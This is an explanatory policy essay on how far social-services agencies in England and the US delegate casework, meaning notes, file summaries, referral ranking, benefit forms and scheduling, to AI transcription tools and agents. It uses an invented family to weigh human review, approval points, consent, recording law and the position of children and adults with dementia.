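# Delegating social-services casework to AI agents when clients are vulnerable and cannot easily consent

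## Casework, clients and what AI agents now do

Casework is the part of social services in which a named worker takes responsibility for one person or family, the client, until the case closes or passes to a colleague. Child protection, care for older and disabled adults, and much of the benefits system rely on it. A caseworker is anyone who handles the client's case, whether a social worker, a benefits officer or a charity employee who helps people apply. The case record is the official file of notes, assessments, plans and decisions about the client. English councils keep it in a case management system, which Data to Insight's *Making sense of AI, RPA and other advanced and integrative software* calls their primary record of work with children and families.

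Social services have begun to let software write notes, summarise referrals, rank urgency, track plans, schedule visits and fill in applications. Many people are affected. In England, just under 400,000 children, about 3% of all children, are in the social care system at any one time, and nearly 84,000 of them are in care, according to *Main findings* (2025) from Ofsted, the national inspectorate.

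### One family's record

The Duartes, an invented family, show how a record grows. Teresa Duarte, 34, lives in a US county with her son Caio, nine, her daughter Lia, three, and her mother Odete, 74, who has early dementia. Teresa lost a cleaning job in the spring and has been depressed since. She speaks Portuguese at home and gets by in English.

The case starts with a referral. Caio's teacher phones the county's child-protection line to report that he comes to school hungry, has a bruise on his forearm and has missed eleven days this term. An intake worker types a summary during the call. A supervisor then uses the summary to decide whether to send anyone and how soon, a step called triage. If the supervisor had decided to do nothing, the referral would still have stayed on file, and the next person to look Teresa up would have learned that somebody once reported her.

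The caseworker, Ruth Hanley, then does the assessment. She visits the home, talks to Teresa, sees Caio alone and calls the school. She writes a note of each conversation, then a longer document on what the family needs and what danger the children are in. Her supervisor reads that document instead of visiting. If the county asks a court to remove the children, the judge and Teresa's lawyer will also use it.

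The plan sets out who will do what, and by when. Teresa will see a doctor and get Caio to school. The county will find Lia a nursery place, ask the adult team to assess Odete, and help Teresa apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food benefit that states run under federal rules. The nursery and the adult team each receive part of the plan and use it as their account of the family. Hanley then visits every two weeks and writes a dated note each time, even when nobody answers the door. When she goes on leave, a colleague who has never met the Duartes takes over, guided by those notes.

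After three months a supervisor reviews the plan against the visit notes and decides whether to continue it, step it up or close the case. When the case closes, Hanley writes a summary of about a page. Hardly anyone will read the whole file again, so most later readers will rely on the summary. An intake worker may open it if Lia's school phones six years later, and Caio may ask for it as an adult.

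Suppose that on the first visit Teresa explains, in her second language, that she grabbed for Caio as he fell off a scooter, but the note records that she grabbed him. Hanley copies the sentence into the assessment. The plan then includes a parenting class, the review counts Teresa's attendance, and the closing summary mentions "physical handling". Each writer relied in good faith on the one before, and the file now attributes Caio's bruise to Teresa instead of the fall.

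### Why clients can seldom protect themselves

A customer who receives a wrong bill can usually spot the mistake, complain, and go elsewhere next time. Lia, who is three, cannot know that a record exists. Caio knows what he told Hanley but not what she wrote. Odete may lack decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. She may have the capacity to choose her meals but not to decide whether to share her medical history.

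Teresa has capacity, but she is ill, short of money and in the middle of a crisis, and the assessment is long and in English. She could ask Hanley to switch off a recorder or strike out a sentence, but Hanley's opinion affects whether she keeps her children, and she may well suspect that a refusal would go on file. People who depend on a benefit for their income have similar reasons not to object. Teresa also cannot go to another agency, because the county has only one for child protection.

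For *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, Nesta, a UK research foundation, brought together 101 people broadly reflective of the public and 36 people receiving social care to discuss one AI note-taking product. Most felt positive about the tool (83% of the public group and 75% of service users), but participants had reservations about its use with young people and victims of abuse, and wanted social workers to ask permission every time. Groups with current service users also asked to help test and review the summaries. The groups were small, but this request is sensible, because only Teresa could tell Hanley that "grabbed him" is wrong.

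### Three kinds of system

A transcription tool records a conversation, turns it into text and drafts a note or assessment from it. Magic Notes, the product in Nesta's sessions, drafts a summary that follows the council's own template, and the social worker corrects it before it goes into the case management system.

A screening tool is a statistical model that scores a referral for risk, to help staff decide whether to investigate. It produces only a number and no text about the family. In the Duartes' case, that number would appear beside the teacher's report and be calculated from data the county already holds.

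An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that uses tools such as a browser, a calendar or the case system to carry out several steps towards a goal. An agent asked to prepare Teresa's SNAP application might find her latest pay slip in the file, open the state's website, fill in the household section and list the documents still missing.

Drafting software can easily become an agent without anyone noticing. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a report from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, notes that sometimes the tool stays the same and people just give it more responsibility. A county that buys a note-taker and later lets it book the follow-up visit now has an agent, perhaps without a new purchase that would prompt a fresh decision.

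### Four degrees of delegation

What matters to the Duartes, then, is less the product's name than its degree of delegation, meaning how far the system may go.

| Degree | What the system may do | In the Duarte case |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Produce text that a person edits and files | It drafts the note of Hanley's first visit from a recording |
| Recommend | Propose a decision that a person makes | It reads the teacher's referral and proposes a visit within 24 hours |
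| Act after approval | Carry out a step once a named person agrees | It fills in the SNAP application and waits for Hanley and Teresa to agree before submitting |
| Act alone | Carry out a step with no one's prior agreement | It sees that a visit is overdue, picks a free slot and texts Teresa the time |

At the first two degrees, a person must act before the output takes effect. This leaves room for human review, which is a check of the output against its source before it takes effect. The third degree depends on an approval point, a step at which the agent must stop until a named person agrees. At the fourth, any check happens after the agent has acted.

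NASCIO describes a similar progression in five phases, from AI that helps staff draft documents to agents that start work before anyone asks. Its phases combine what a system can do with what staff allow it to do. It is better to separate the two, because a county can own an agent that can submit applications and still allow it only to draft them.

### How far adoption has gone

In British social care, transcription tools have spread furthest. The Ada Lovelace Institute found 85 local authorities using them, according to CARE, a Christian policy charity. CARE's article also reports errors that social workers found in the drafts. England has 153 authorities responsible for children's social care, so 85 would be just over half if all of them were English, and a smaller share of the whole if the count includes Scotland and Wales. Nesta reports that more than 100 UK councils are piloting one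 such tool, Magic Notes. The two counts overlap, so they should not be added. A council can also pilot some tools while another is already in place. When Suffolk answered a freedom of information request, it was piloting Magic Notes and a rival product before choosing between them, and Microsoft's Copilot was already available for general use.

Figures for AI of any kind are weaker. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, surveyed English councils from December 2024 to February 2025 for *State of the sector* (2025). Of those using or exploring AI, 31% named children's social care and 44% adult social care. Only about a third of councils replied, so these percentages cannot be taken as national figures. In a survey of 37 county and unitary authorities in early 2025, which UKAuthority reported in *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*, 85% used AI. Of those users,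 54% had AI in children's services, which is a little under half of all the authorities surveyed.

As late as March 2026, when the Department for Education opened a call for evidence on *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), it said it had limited information on how such technology was used in practice. In July the Local Government Association published *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a national survey covering whether authorities' children's services teams currently use AI, which tools they use, whether an AI strategy covers the service and whether staff have guidance. Separate questions about tools and guidance are useful because a council can have one without the other. But the questions appear to be addressed to people who run data and technology functions, who may not know what a caseworker pastes into a general chatbot. National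 guidance for England, the Department for Education and Department of Health and Social Care's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), was not published until 20 November 2026 and is non-statutory.

In a poll by the UK trade magazine Community Care, 30% of 861 practitioners said they used AI in their daily work, compared with 21% of 713 in September 2024 (*Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*). The later poll was taken before July 2025, and readers who answer polls about AI may differ from those who don't.

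The largest US survey is more recent and found higher AI use. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that 63.5% had used AI in their current role, including 60.6% of those in child welfare and family services. Writing was the most common use. 32.5% used AI for correspondence and reports and 29.1% for clinical documentation, while 4.2% used it to predict risk. More than half of respondents worked in mental health, so the survey is a poor guide to public agencies like Hanley's.

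Only 57 of the roughly 1,100 survey respondents who answered the question said that their organisation had built AI into most of its processes. But 44.7% of respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, while 11.9% used products made for human services. Much of this use seems to come from individual workers who have taken up general tools faster than their employers have.

Agents are at an earlier stage. NASCIO reported in March 2026 that eight states had some agentic tools in production, but most of the projects it describes have little to do with casework, such as a Texas transport department's complaints system, a review of Virginia's regulations and a search in Tennessee for new administrative software. Alaska comes closest, as it is considering agents that would fill in forms and check eligibility on its residents' portal. A pilot in Riverside County, California, has tried an agent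 on benefit applications. In England, researchers at the University of Warwick sent information requests to 14 councils about AI in triage and similar work. The entry for Wolverhampton shows that an announced system may not yet be in use, since its chatbot was still being set up and human operators were taking every call.

Vendors describe a much larger role for AI agents. Salesforce promotes agents that would gather a child's health, school and financial history, compare it with agency policy and bring the results to the caseworker. In an article published before its pilot with caseworkers had begun, the company promises fewer errors and "huge spikes" in productivity. Within a few paragraphs, the article moves from summarising files to finding patterns that could inform a child's removal from home, which is a very different task to delegate. techUK, the technology industry's trade body,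 was more restrained, telling the Department for Education that AI in children's social care is still in an early, exploratory phase and is used mostly for summaries, transcription and searches of existing records.

### The case for delegation

The strongest reason to delegate is the time that writing takes. Administration takes up 80% of children's social workers' time, according to CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency*. In adult social care in Swindon, a Care Act assessment, the statutory assessment of an adult's needs, took an hour and a half of conversation and four hours of writing up. With an AI tool, the write-up took an hour and a half, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

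According to the same press release, the conversation also shrank, from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. The department counts this as a saving. The social worker may no longer have had to stop and take notes, or the client may have had an hour less to be heard.

Tools that record visits do more than save time. Social workers in Kingston, London, traditionally took few notes during visits to keep the meeting personal, which meant a longer write-up afterwards, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Recording the visit removes that trade-off. In Solihull, a member of the public felt less anxious during an assessment because the practitioner was not writing, according to *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, a case study from CIPFA, the public finance institute. Notes that social workers take by hand have flaws too, and service users in Nesta's sessions were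 more likely than the general public to question their accuracy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff across 17 authorities in England and Scotland and found that financial pressure, staff shortages and paperwork were driving the spread of transcription tools, as Government Transformation reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Nearly all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. But councils judged the tools more on efficiency than on what happened to the people receiving care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, so there is little evidence that clients end up better off. Whether they do depends on how the saved time is used. One participant in Nesta's sessions, thinking as a manager, would have given each worker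 five more cases. Solihull listed capacity for additional work among the benefits and set a £50,000 savings target. Taking on more cases helps families who are waiting, but it gives Hanley no more time with the Duartes.

The argument from unclaimed benefits is different, because the harm comes from work that nobody does. Some households that qualify for SNAP do not apply, or give up partway. NASCIO cites an Accenture study in which 49% of citizens had trouble navigating government websites, and Teresa would have to navigate them in her second language while depressed. If someone had helped her claim benefits when she lost her job in the spring, with or without an agent, Caio might not have come to school hungry, and his teacher would have had less to report.

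## Choosing which tasks to hand over

An agent that can fill in Teresa's SNAP form can also draft a recommendation to take Caio into care, so a county that approves "an agent for casework" may have approved more than it meant to. For each task, the county needs to decide whether to delegate it at all and, if so, how much. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says too many state officials consider how they will use AI before asking whether they should. It recommends that agencies define the problem together with the people affected, look at alternatives, and go ahead only if the evidence shows that the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

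Some problems may not need an agent. *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools*, a guide from the Nava Labs team that built Riverside County's pilot agent, reports that caseworkers there were asking clients for the same details several times because the county's systems did not connect. Connecting the systems might have solved part of that problem. For a process that never varies, Nava Labs suggests scripted automation, which behaves more predictably than an agent.

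### Five questions about each task

A task should be small enough to have one effect. "Scheduling" is too broad because it includes finding a free slot, texting Teresa and recording that she was out, and a mistake in each causes different harm. The county can then ask five questions about each task.

The choice of tasks to hand over should depend partly on whether someone can undo a mistake. *AI Innovation in State and Local Governments Requires Reversibility* (2026), an article in StateTech, a magazine run by the technology seller CDW, says agencies can expand their use of agents with confidence when they can track, audit and undo every action. This is a good test, but software can pass it too easily unless it is applied to the effect on the family. Hanley can restore an earlier version of her note, but the nursery and the adult team still have their copies.

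Whether a task is suitable to hand over depends partly on how soon someone would notice a mistake. Plausible mistakes go unnoticed the longest. Nava Labs' agent found a mailing address in one client's file and answered "No" when asked whether the client was homeless. Caseworkers caught the mistake because they knew that people without a home can still have a mailing address. A new caseworker might have missed it, and new caseworkers are common. *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare* (Schwartz, 2026) puts annual turnover among Florida's child protective investigators at 64%.

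Someone who uses an AI agent for personal errands lives with the results. When a caseworker uses one, the caseworker is responsible for what it does, but the client lives with the consequences, as Nava Labs' *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* points out. Staff satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a county has delegated the right amount of work to agents.

One consideration is whether the task needs professional discretion, meaning a trained person's choice between several defensible answers. One test is whether two good caseworkers with the same facts would do the same thing. They would enter the same date of birth for their client Teresa, but they might well disagree about which of her visits belong in a summary.

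Whether to hand over a task depends partly on whether the client could contest the result. Teresa would have to know about the result, understand it and have somewhere to complain. She will get a letter about her SNAP application and can appeal, but she can't contest an agent's summary of her file because nobody will tell her about it.

The answers set a ceiling on delegation, by a rule of thumb:

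1. If the task consists entirely of discretion, delegate none of it.
2. If it needs some real discretion, go no higher than "recommend".
3. If it needs little or none, but nobody could undo a mistake or would notice it in time, go no higher than "act after approval".
4. If the client bears the mistake and has no realistic way to contest it, go one degree lower.
5. Keep "act alone" for tasks that none of these rules catches.

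| Task | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Who would notice, and when? | Who bears it? | Discretion needed | Could the client contest it? | Highest degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a visit and drafting the note | Yes, until others copy it | Hanley, if she checks it that day | The family | Some | Only if Teresa sees the note | Draft |
| Summarising a file | Yes, until someone relies on it | Perhaps nobody | The family | Much | No | Draft |
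| Ranking referrals | Not if a child comes to harm | Perhaps nobody, if the rank is too low | The child | Much | No | Draft, with one exception |
| Booking a visit in the diary | Yes | Hanley or Teresa, within days | Mostly Hanley | None | Yes, by phone | Act alone |
| Texting a parent | No | Teresa, at once, if the text reaches her | Teresa | Little | Yes, by replying | Act after approval |
| Filling in and submitting a SNAP form | Yes, but slowly | Teresa, when the decision arrives | Teresa | Little | Yes, on appeal | Act after approval |
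| Closing a case | Only on paper | Late, because visits have stopped | The children | Much | Teresa could, the children could not | Draft |
| Recommending removal of a child | Not fully | Late | The children and Teresa | Nothing but discretion | In court, perhaps after the removal | None |

Nava Labs delegated less of the form to its agent than the table allows. The agent could have submitted applications, but the team left that step to the caseworker and client to preserve trust and accountability. That is sensible while a tool is new, because submitting the application gives both of them a final reason to check it.

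Removal has a ceiling of "none", although a judge would still decide, because a written recommendation puts pressure on whoever reads it. If the agent recommended removal, Hanley disagreed and Caio was then hurt, the file would show that she had overruled a warning. Many workers in her position would go along with the agent. The agent may still help find documents for the court, but each of those jobs is a separate task with its own ceiling.

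### Two hard cases: ranking referrals and summarising files

The argument for letting an agent rank referrals is that a supervisor who reads them in order of arrival may reach the most urgent one late. If forty arrive over a weekend, the most urgent may be the thirty-eighth. An agent could read all forty in minutes and propose an order, and the supervisor would still make the decision.

But the proposed order affects the supervisor's review before she has agreed to it. She reads the top of the list first, while she is fresh, and may not reach the bottom until the next day. It is also harder to detect when the agent ranks a case too low than when it ranks one too high. If it ranks Caio too high, Hanley visits and soon finds out, but if it ranks him too low, nobody visits, and the county may learn of the mistake only when his teacher phones again or he ends up in hospital.

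The agent should therefore draft a short statement of the facts in each referral, such as the child's age, the injury and who saw it, and leave the ranking to the supervisor. Under the exception in the table, the agent may recommend reading a referral sooner, but never later. When visits are scarce, moving Caio up moves another child down, so such recommendations are acceptable only if the supervisor still reads every referral within the normal time limit.

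The state and local officials whose discussion Schwartz reports wanted eventually to use AI to find the children most likely to suffer serious injury or death, but agreed government was not ready. Yet Schwartz also describes a supervisor with 50 active cases who asks a system which families need urgent attention this week, and treats the answer as support for her decision. The system would use appointment dates, missed check-ins and "emerging risk factors". Anyone can check a date against the diary, but picking out emerging risk factors is close to the prediction the officials had postponed.

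File summaries are hard to hand over for a different reason. "Draft" is a safe degree because a person corrects the text, and Hanley can correct a visit note because she was at the visit. But a colleague who takes over the Duartes' case asks for a summary because she hasn't read the file. She may notice an odd sentence, but she can't tell from the summary that it leaves out Teresa's account of the scooter.

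However, caseworkers' use of files was not very careful before AI. Schwartz imagines a caseworker with 40 families looking for one detail at two in the morning in a file of thousands of pages. She will not read it all, so without an AI summary she would realistically skim the file or call a colleague who has left. An AI summary is better than either if it finds the right page.

So "draft" is the right degree, on two conditions. The worker who knows the family should check the summary before she hands the case over, because her successor can't. Anyone who wants to use a statement from it in an assessment or a court paper should read the original first. Arizona's child-safety department built a search tool that gives staff the exact wording of its policy manual instead of a paraphrase, and a tool for case files could return dated passages in the same way. The problem arises wherever people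 read a summary before the original, as they may with the referral summary tool of the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service.

### What the guidance permits and forbids

In a child-welfare report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, Schwartz writes that no AI system should ever make a decision about a child's safety or permanency, meaning where the child will live in the long term. The report includes this prohibition even though IBM's child-welfare lead co-signed the foreword, so the company has an interest in the subject. Schwartz wrote it after a meeting of agency leaders, researchers and industry in late 2025. It encourages using AI for policy search, file summaries, redaction and training simulations. It does not discuss agents that act alone. The nearest example is an assistant in Washington, D.C., that scans court orders and drafts the service requests they call for.

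The Federation of American Scientists would go further and prohibit AI in "family policing", a name critics give to child-protection investigations and removals. The ban would cover tools that help choose whom to investigate and, if read broadly, Hanley's transcription tool as well. Even read narrowly, it conflicts with Schwartz's report, which leaves risk prediction for later.

England's November 2026 guidance on AI in social care is aimed mainly at councils and covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The Department for Education expects further resources to build on it. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement of the guidance did not mention agents, but it listed "identifying gaps in support" alongside transcription and translation, which are very different kinds of work. A system could spot that nobody has assessed Odete just by comparing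 the plan with the file, but it would have to judge Teresa as a mother to say that she lacks parenting support.

The same department's earlier advice for care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), accepts that AI can write care plans but requires staff to check that each plan is accurate. It also warns that there is little evidence AI can make plans truly personal. An accuracy check may therefore not be enough, because a plan could get every fact about Odete right and still give her a day she would hate.

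*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), from the US research organisation the Urban Institute, sets out four principles for state and local agencies using AI agents: define a purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and keep an accessible audit trail. There are separate guides for agents that face staff and agents that face the public. A US federal resource page recommends the playbook to agencies that run cash assistance, as a way to think through where human review remains essential. The principles are general enough to apply equally to making a diary entry and to removing a child from their home, so an agency still needs a way to distinguish between such tasks.

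NASCIO is more specific about approval. It wants a person to approve destructive or sensitive actions, such as deleting data, transferring funds and publishing content. These examples come from a list of security practices, and none is casework. Closing the Duartes' case deletes nothing and moves no money, so a county that worked only from those examples could let an agent close it without a person's approval.

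Technology companies are already outlining agents that act alone. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an agent approves routine SNAP renewals without a caseworker if it detects no change in income and its confidence score reaches 92%. Apart from US limits on who may certify a food-benefit claim, the danger is that the agent could miss a change in income and still have a very high confidence score.

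### Are administrative tasks safe?

Much of this guidance follows a simple rule that administrative tasks are safe to delegate and decisions are not. The rule is easy for staff to remember, and it keeps software out of removal decisions. But it sorts tasks by what people call them, and a task called administrative can determine the outcome of a case without anyone making a decision.

Suppose an agent managing Hanley's diary books visits for Tuesday mornings, just after Teresa has found cleaning work on Tuesdays. Teresa misses two visits, and the agent records "no access" each time. At the three-month review, the supervisor sees two failed visits and steps up the plan, although nobody has decided that Teresa was uncooperative. Under the table, the agent can book visits alone because Teresa can phone to change the time, but Hanley should write the entry for a missed visit, after asking why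 it happened.

Redaction, the removal of private details before a file goes to someone else, is riskier to hand over than it looks. Schwartz first describes it as work that takes human time but not human judgment and that AI can handle, but later reports that current tools are only about 80% accurate and that people must check the results. If a tool misses one private detail in five, a file with 50 of them goes out with ten still showing. Those ten could include a foster carer's address, which no one can make private again once the file is sent.

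Fraud flags fail in the same way. A flag can delay benefits even though it only marks a claim for attention and is not formally a decision. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a fraud-detection system in California wrongly flagged 600,000 people, and lists it among automated systems that delayed unemployment benefits.

The rule can also be too strict. Choosing between two free appointment slots is a decision, but a mistake can usually be fixed with a phone call. Dividing tasks into internal and public-facing ones doesn't help much either, although NASCIO expects states to give agents more freedom internally first. Teresa can reply to a text message to say the time is wrong, but she can't correct a file summary, because it stays inside the agency and she will never see it.

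### The cost of waiting

Requiring a senior signature on every task can also harm clients. Teresa's children go without food while her SNAP form waits for approval, and she can no more contest the delay than she could contest a bad summary. The US National Academies recommend governance that scales with the risk of each use, with streamlined guidelines for low-risk tools. Excessive checking can also make the work less safe. Nava Labs warns that too many approval requests lead tired caseworkers to accept whatever the agent suggests. If Hanley has to approve every diary entry, she has less attention left for the SNAP form.

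But the objection supports some kinds of delegation much better than others. Swindon saved hours on writing up assessments by delegating the drafting, which is the lowest degree of delegation. In Peterborough, an assistant built on an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge advised staff. It answered more than 1,200 of their questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. That is some 300 hours in total. But ranking referrals only changes who waits and doesn't create extra visits.

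For the SNAP form, the county can keep the approval point and shorten the wait. The agent can fill in the form overnight, Hanley and Teresa can go through it the next day, and a named deputy can step in when Hanley is on leave. Before introducing the agent, managers should also record how long each task takes and how often staff get it wrong, so that they have a baseline for comparison. They should repeat the test whenever the software changes, because accuracy can drop, as it did at first when Arizona moved its policy search tool to a newer model.

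## Consent, notice and refusal

Once the county has decided to let a tool draft the note of Hanley's first visit, it has to decide what to tell Teresa and what happens if she refuses. A form with a single signature would be quick, but it would treat four questions with different answers as one.

| Question | In the Duarte case | What a "no" does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the client consent to the service? | Teresa may accept or decline help with her SNAP form | The help stops, but she can't decline the child-protection inquiry |
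| Does the client consent to being recorded? | Hanley wants to leave her phone recording on the kitchen table | Hanley takes notes by hand |
| What is the legal ground for processing the data? | The agency keeps a file on the family | Usually nothing, because the ground is a public duty and not Teresa's agreement |
| Does the client agree to the use of AI? | Software drafts the note, summarises the file or fills in the form | It varies, and often nobody asks |

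A client who refuses to be recorded may not realise that their social worker is still using an AI tool. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, a researcher from the Ada Lovelace Institute said that when a client was uncomfortable with a recording, some social workers dictated their notes into the same tool in the car.

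Croydon Council, in London, asks for explicit consent every time it records a conversation. According to its *Magic Notes use in Social Care*, it does not ask when the same product summarises documents already on file, because that involves no recording and captures no new data. This is defensible in law, but if a client refused recording to keep her words away from AI, the AI would still process them the next time somebody used it to summarise her file.

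### Why consent to a public authority rarely counts

If the Duartes lived in an English borough, the council would need a legal ground for everything it did with their personal data under the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Consent is one ground, but it counts only if freely given. GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* treats free consent as unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly if one of them is a public authority. The EU's national regulators took the same view in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020).

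People who depend on a service or fear the consequences of refusing may feel they have to agree, according to *When is consent appropriate?*, a guide from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator. In one of its examples, a housing association asks applicants about past convictions, and an applicant with few other places to live has no real choice but to agree.

Clients must also be able to withdraw consent, but a council can't delete its record of a safeguarding inquiry because a parent has changed her mind. *Guide for local authorities on consent in data protection* (2025), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), gives the example of a worker who asks for consent to a referral but will make it whatever the client answers. Asking in that case gives the client a false sense of control. LOTI suggests that forms use "I understand" instead of "I consent". The ICO does,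 however, allow public authorities to rely on consent where people can refuse without consequences, as with a survey of a council gym's members. It is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

To use personal data, councils mostly rely on a legal obligation or on public task, which means they need the data for a function the law gives them. Health, ethnicity and other sensitive data need a second condition, usually the provision of social care or a substantial public interest such as safeguarding. LOTI lists benefits, fraud investigations and safeguarding among the purposes for which people have no choice about the use of their data.

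East Sussex County Council's children's services say in *What is the legal basis for processing your information?* that using AI tools does not change their legal basis for processing information. This is reasonable when software drafts a note that a social worker would otherwise type, but less convincing when an agent infers something new about a family, because the council must then show that its task requires the new information too.

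A charity that helps people apply for benefits usually has no public task, but it can often rely on its legitimate interests if the client's own interests do not outweigh them. Since 5 February 2026 it may also be able to rely on "recognised legitimate interest", which covers safeguarding vulnerable people (Mayer Brown, *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest*, 2026). Consent to a charity can be real, because a client like Teresa can walk out and fill in the form herself.

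A council that does not rely on consent as its legal ground must still tell people what it does with their data, let them see it and correct mistakes. When the legal ground is public task, people have no right to erasure but may object, as the ICO's *Public task* explains. Since 19 June 2026 they have also had a right to complain directly to the body that holds their data, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026). Separate rights apply to decisions that a system makes without human involvement.

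A person's refusal can prevent staff from using an AI tool even when data-protection law doesn't require consent. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which the ICO reviewed, treats public task as the likely legal basis for using the data and tells staff that they need not ask for explicit consent. But the common-law duty of confidentiality also applies, and staff rely on implied consent to meet it. If the person refuses, that consent no longer exists and staff can't use the tool. NHS England also says that a data-protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, is highly likely to be legally required.

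### What councils tell their clients

English councils that use Magic Notes give different legal grounds for it. Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice* (2026) cites public task but says the council will not record anyone who objects at the start. Nottingham City Council's *Privacy notice* says clients can't object to the processing behind the council's statutory functions but can object to the recording. Both notices treat objections to recording separately from the legal ground for processing. Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice* and Croydon's notice cite consent as the ground for using the tool, and Bradford Council's *Privacy Notice* cites both public task and consent.

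Whether a council relies on consent or public task matters when a client objects halfway through a meeting. Redcar and Cleveland, Croydon and Lambeth all stop recording but use what they already have, reasoning that the meeting would otherwise have been ineffective. This is at least consistent for a council that relies on public task. A council that relies on consent no longer has a legal basis for drafting anything further from the audio, although what it did before the objection remains lawful.

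The reasoning is also weak, because Hanley was at the meeting and can write up the first half by hand. Whichever ground a council uses, the better rule is to delete the partial recording unless the client wants it kept or it contains evidence of serious harm. If it is kept because of such evidence, a manager should record the reason and tell the client.

### Recording and confidentiality in the United States

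The Duartes' county has no general duty, as it would under the GDPR, to name a legal ground for each use of data. The rules come largely from federal and state laws on recording conversations. Federal wiretap law allows a person to record a conversation she takes part in, so Hanley's agreement is enough under that law. Some states, including California and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree. Teresa would therefore have a legal right to refuse the recorder in California. New York requires only one person's agreement, so whether she could refuse there would depend on the county's policy.

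Confidentiality rules depend on the kind of record. Federal child-welfare funding requires states to keep child-abuse records confidential, and SNAP rules limit who may see an applicant's details. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, binds most doctors and hospitals but usually not a child-protection office. Sharing drug and alcohol treatment records generally requires the patient's written consent. Teresa's agreement to a recording therefore doesn't settle whether the county may send the transcript to a software company. A county lawyer has to check that for each kind of record before the county starts using the tool.

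### A young child

As a rule of thumb for all four of the clients that follow, anyone's refusal should be enough to switch the tool off, but consent should count only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. Refusal can be this easy because it removes only the tool, and the worker can still write by hand.

In England, a person with parental responsibility decides for Lia, who is three. Children under 16 can decide for themselves if they understand enough about the matter, a test called Gillick competence after a 1985 court case. LOTI points out that there is no fixed age for consenting to data use, except for online services, and that councils need not automatically ask a parent. Caio, who is nine, can probably understand that a phone will write down what he says, but perhaps not that a judge may read it.

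Even if Caio understands, his agreement may mean little. The social work director of Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, told the CELCIS webinar that some parents and carers had refused but no children had. The director thought children might be more likely to conform because of the power imbalance. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some children were uneasy about a recording device after bad experiences of police interviews. If Caio goes quiet or keeps looking at the phone, Hanley should turn it off without waiting for him to ask.

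Teresa would normally consent on Caio's behalf, but the inquiry is about whether she hurt him. She might refuse because she fears what he will say, or agree because she hopes to read it later. Hanley should not rely on her consent. If she refuses, Hanley cannot record Caio but can still talk to him and write down his words. If a court may need his exact account, a note-taking app is no substitute for a planned interview under the rules for child witnesses.

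Caio may also mention a classmate whose father hits him. The classmate never agreed to anything, but Hanley can't ignore what she has heard. She should make a separate referral for him and take his name out of Caio's note. NHS England similarly advises staff to remove unnecessary details about other people from the record.

### An adult with dementia

Odete may well be able to decide about the recorder. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, Hanley must presume that she can, and must give her all practicable help to decide before concluding that she can't. That could mean visiting in the morning, when she is clearer, and playing her ten seconds of a recording to show her what the phone does.

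If Odete still can't decide, an attorney she appointed for health and welfare or a court-appointed deputy decides for her. Being Odete's daughter does not by itself give Teresa that power. If there is no attorney or deputy, NHS England tells staff to look for any earlier objection to such tools and then act in the person's best interests. Saving Hanley an hour serves the council's interest, so Hanley needs a reason that concerns Odete, such as that she forgets what she was saying whenever someone looks down to write.

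A relative who manages Odete's money as her attorney may refuse the recorder to protect her privacy or to keep her complaints about him off the file. If he refuses, Hanley should leave it off, see Odete alone and write down her words as closely as she can. If Hanley suspects abuse, she should start a safeguarding inquiry and report him to the Office of the Public Guardian, which investigates concerns about attorneys. If he agrees to the recorder but it distresses Odete, Hanley should turn it off. She also needs to tell paid carers and visitors who come in during the conversation about the recorder, and she can pause it until they have answered or left.

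Some councils keep these tools out of capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others allow them if the client consents and the worker reviews the output, according to a summary of the Ada Lovelace Institute's research by CASCAIDr, an advice organisation for adult social care. Leaving them out of capacity assessments is the safer choice because long pauses and puzzled looks are part of the evidence, and the British Association of Social Workers' *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) warns that a recording can't pick up non-verbal cues.

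### A parent under a child-protection inquiry

Teresa has capacity, so nobody else may decide for her, but she lacks a safe way to refuse. If Hanley writes "mother declined to be recorded" in the assessment, a supervisor or judge may infer that Teresa has something to hide. The refusal belongs in the tool's settings or on an administrative page, separate from the account of her parenting.

The ICO's guide has a useful example of how to ask for consent. A doctor who offers to pass a cancer patient's details to a charity can obtain free consent if he makes the offer neutrally and makes clear that the patient's answer won't affect the treatment. Hanley can ask about the recorder in the same way, though Teresa has more to fear than the patient. Hanley should also explain that a recording might help Teresa. It could have shown that she grabbed *for* Caio as he fell, if the council still had the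 audio when she disputed the note.

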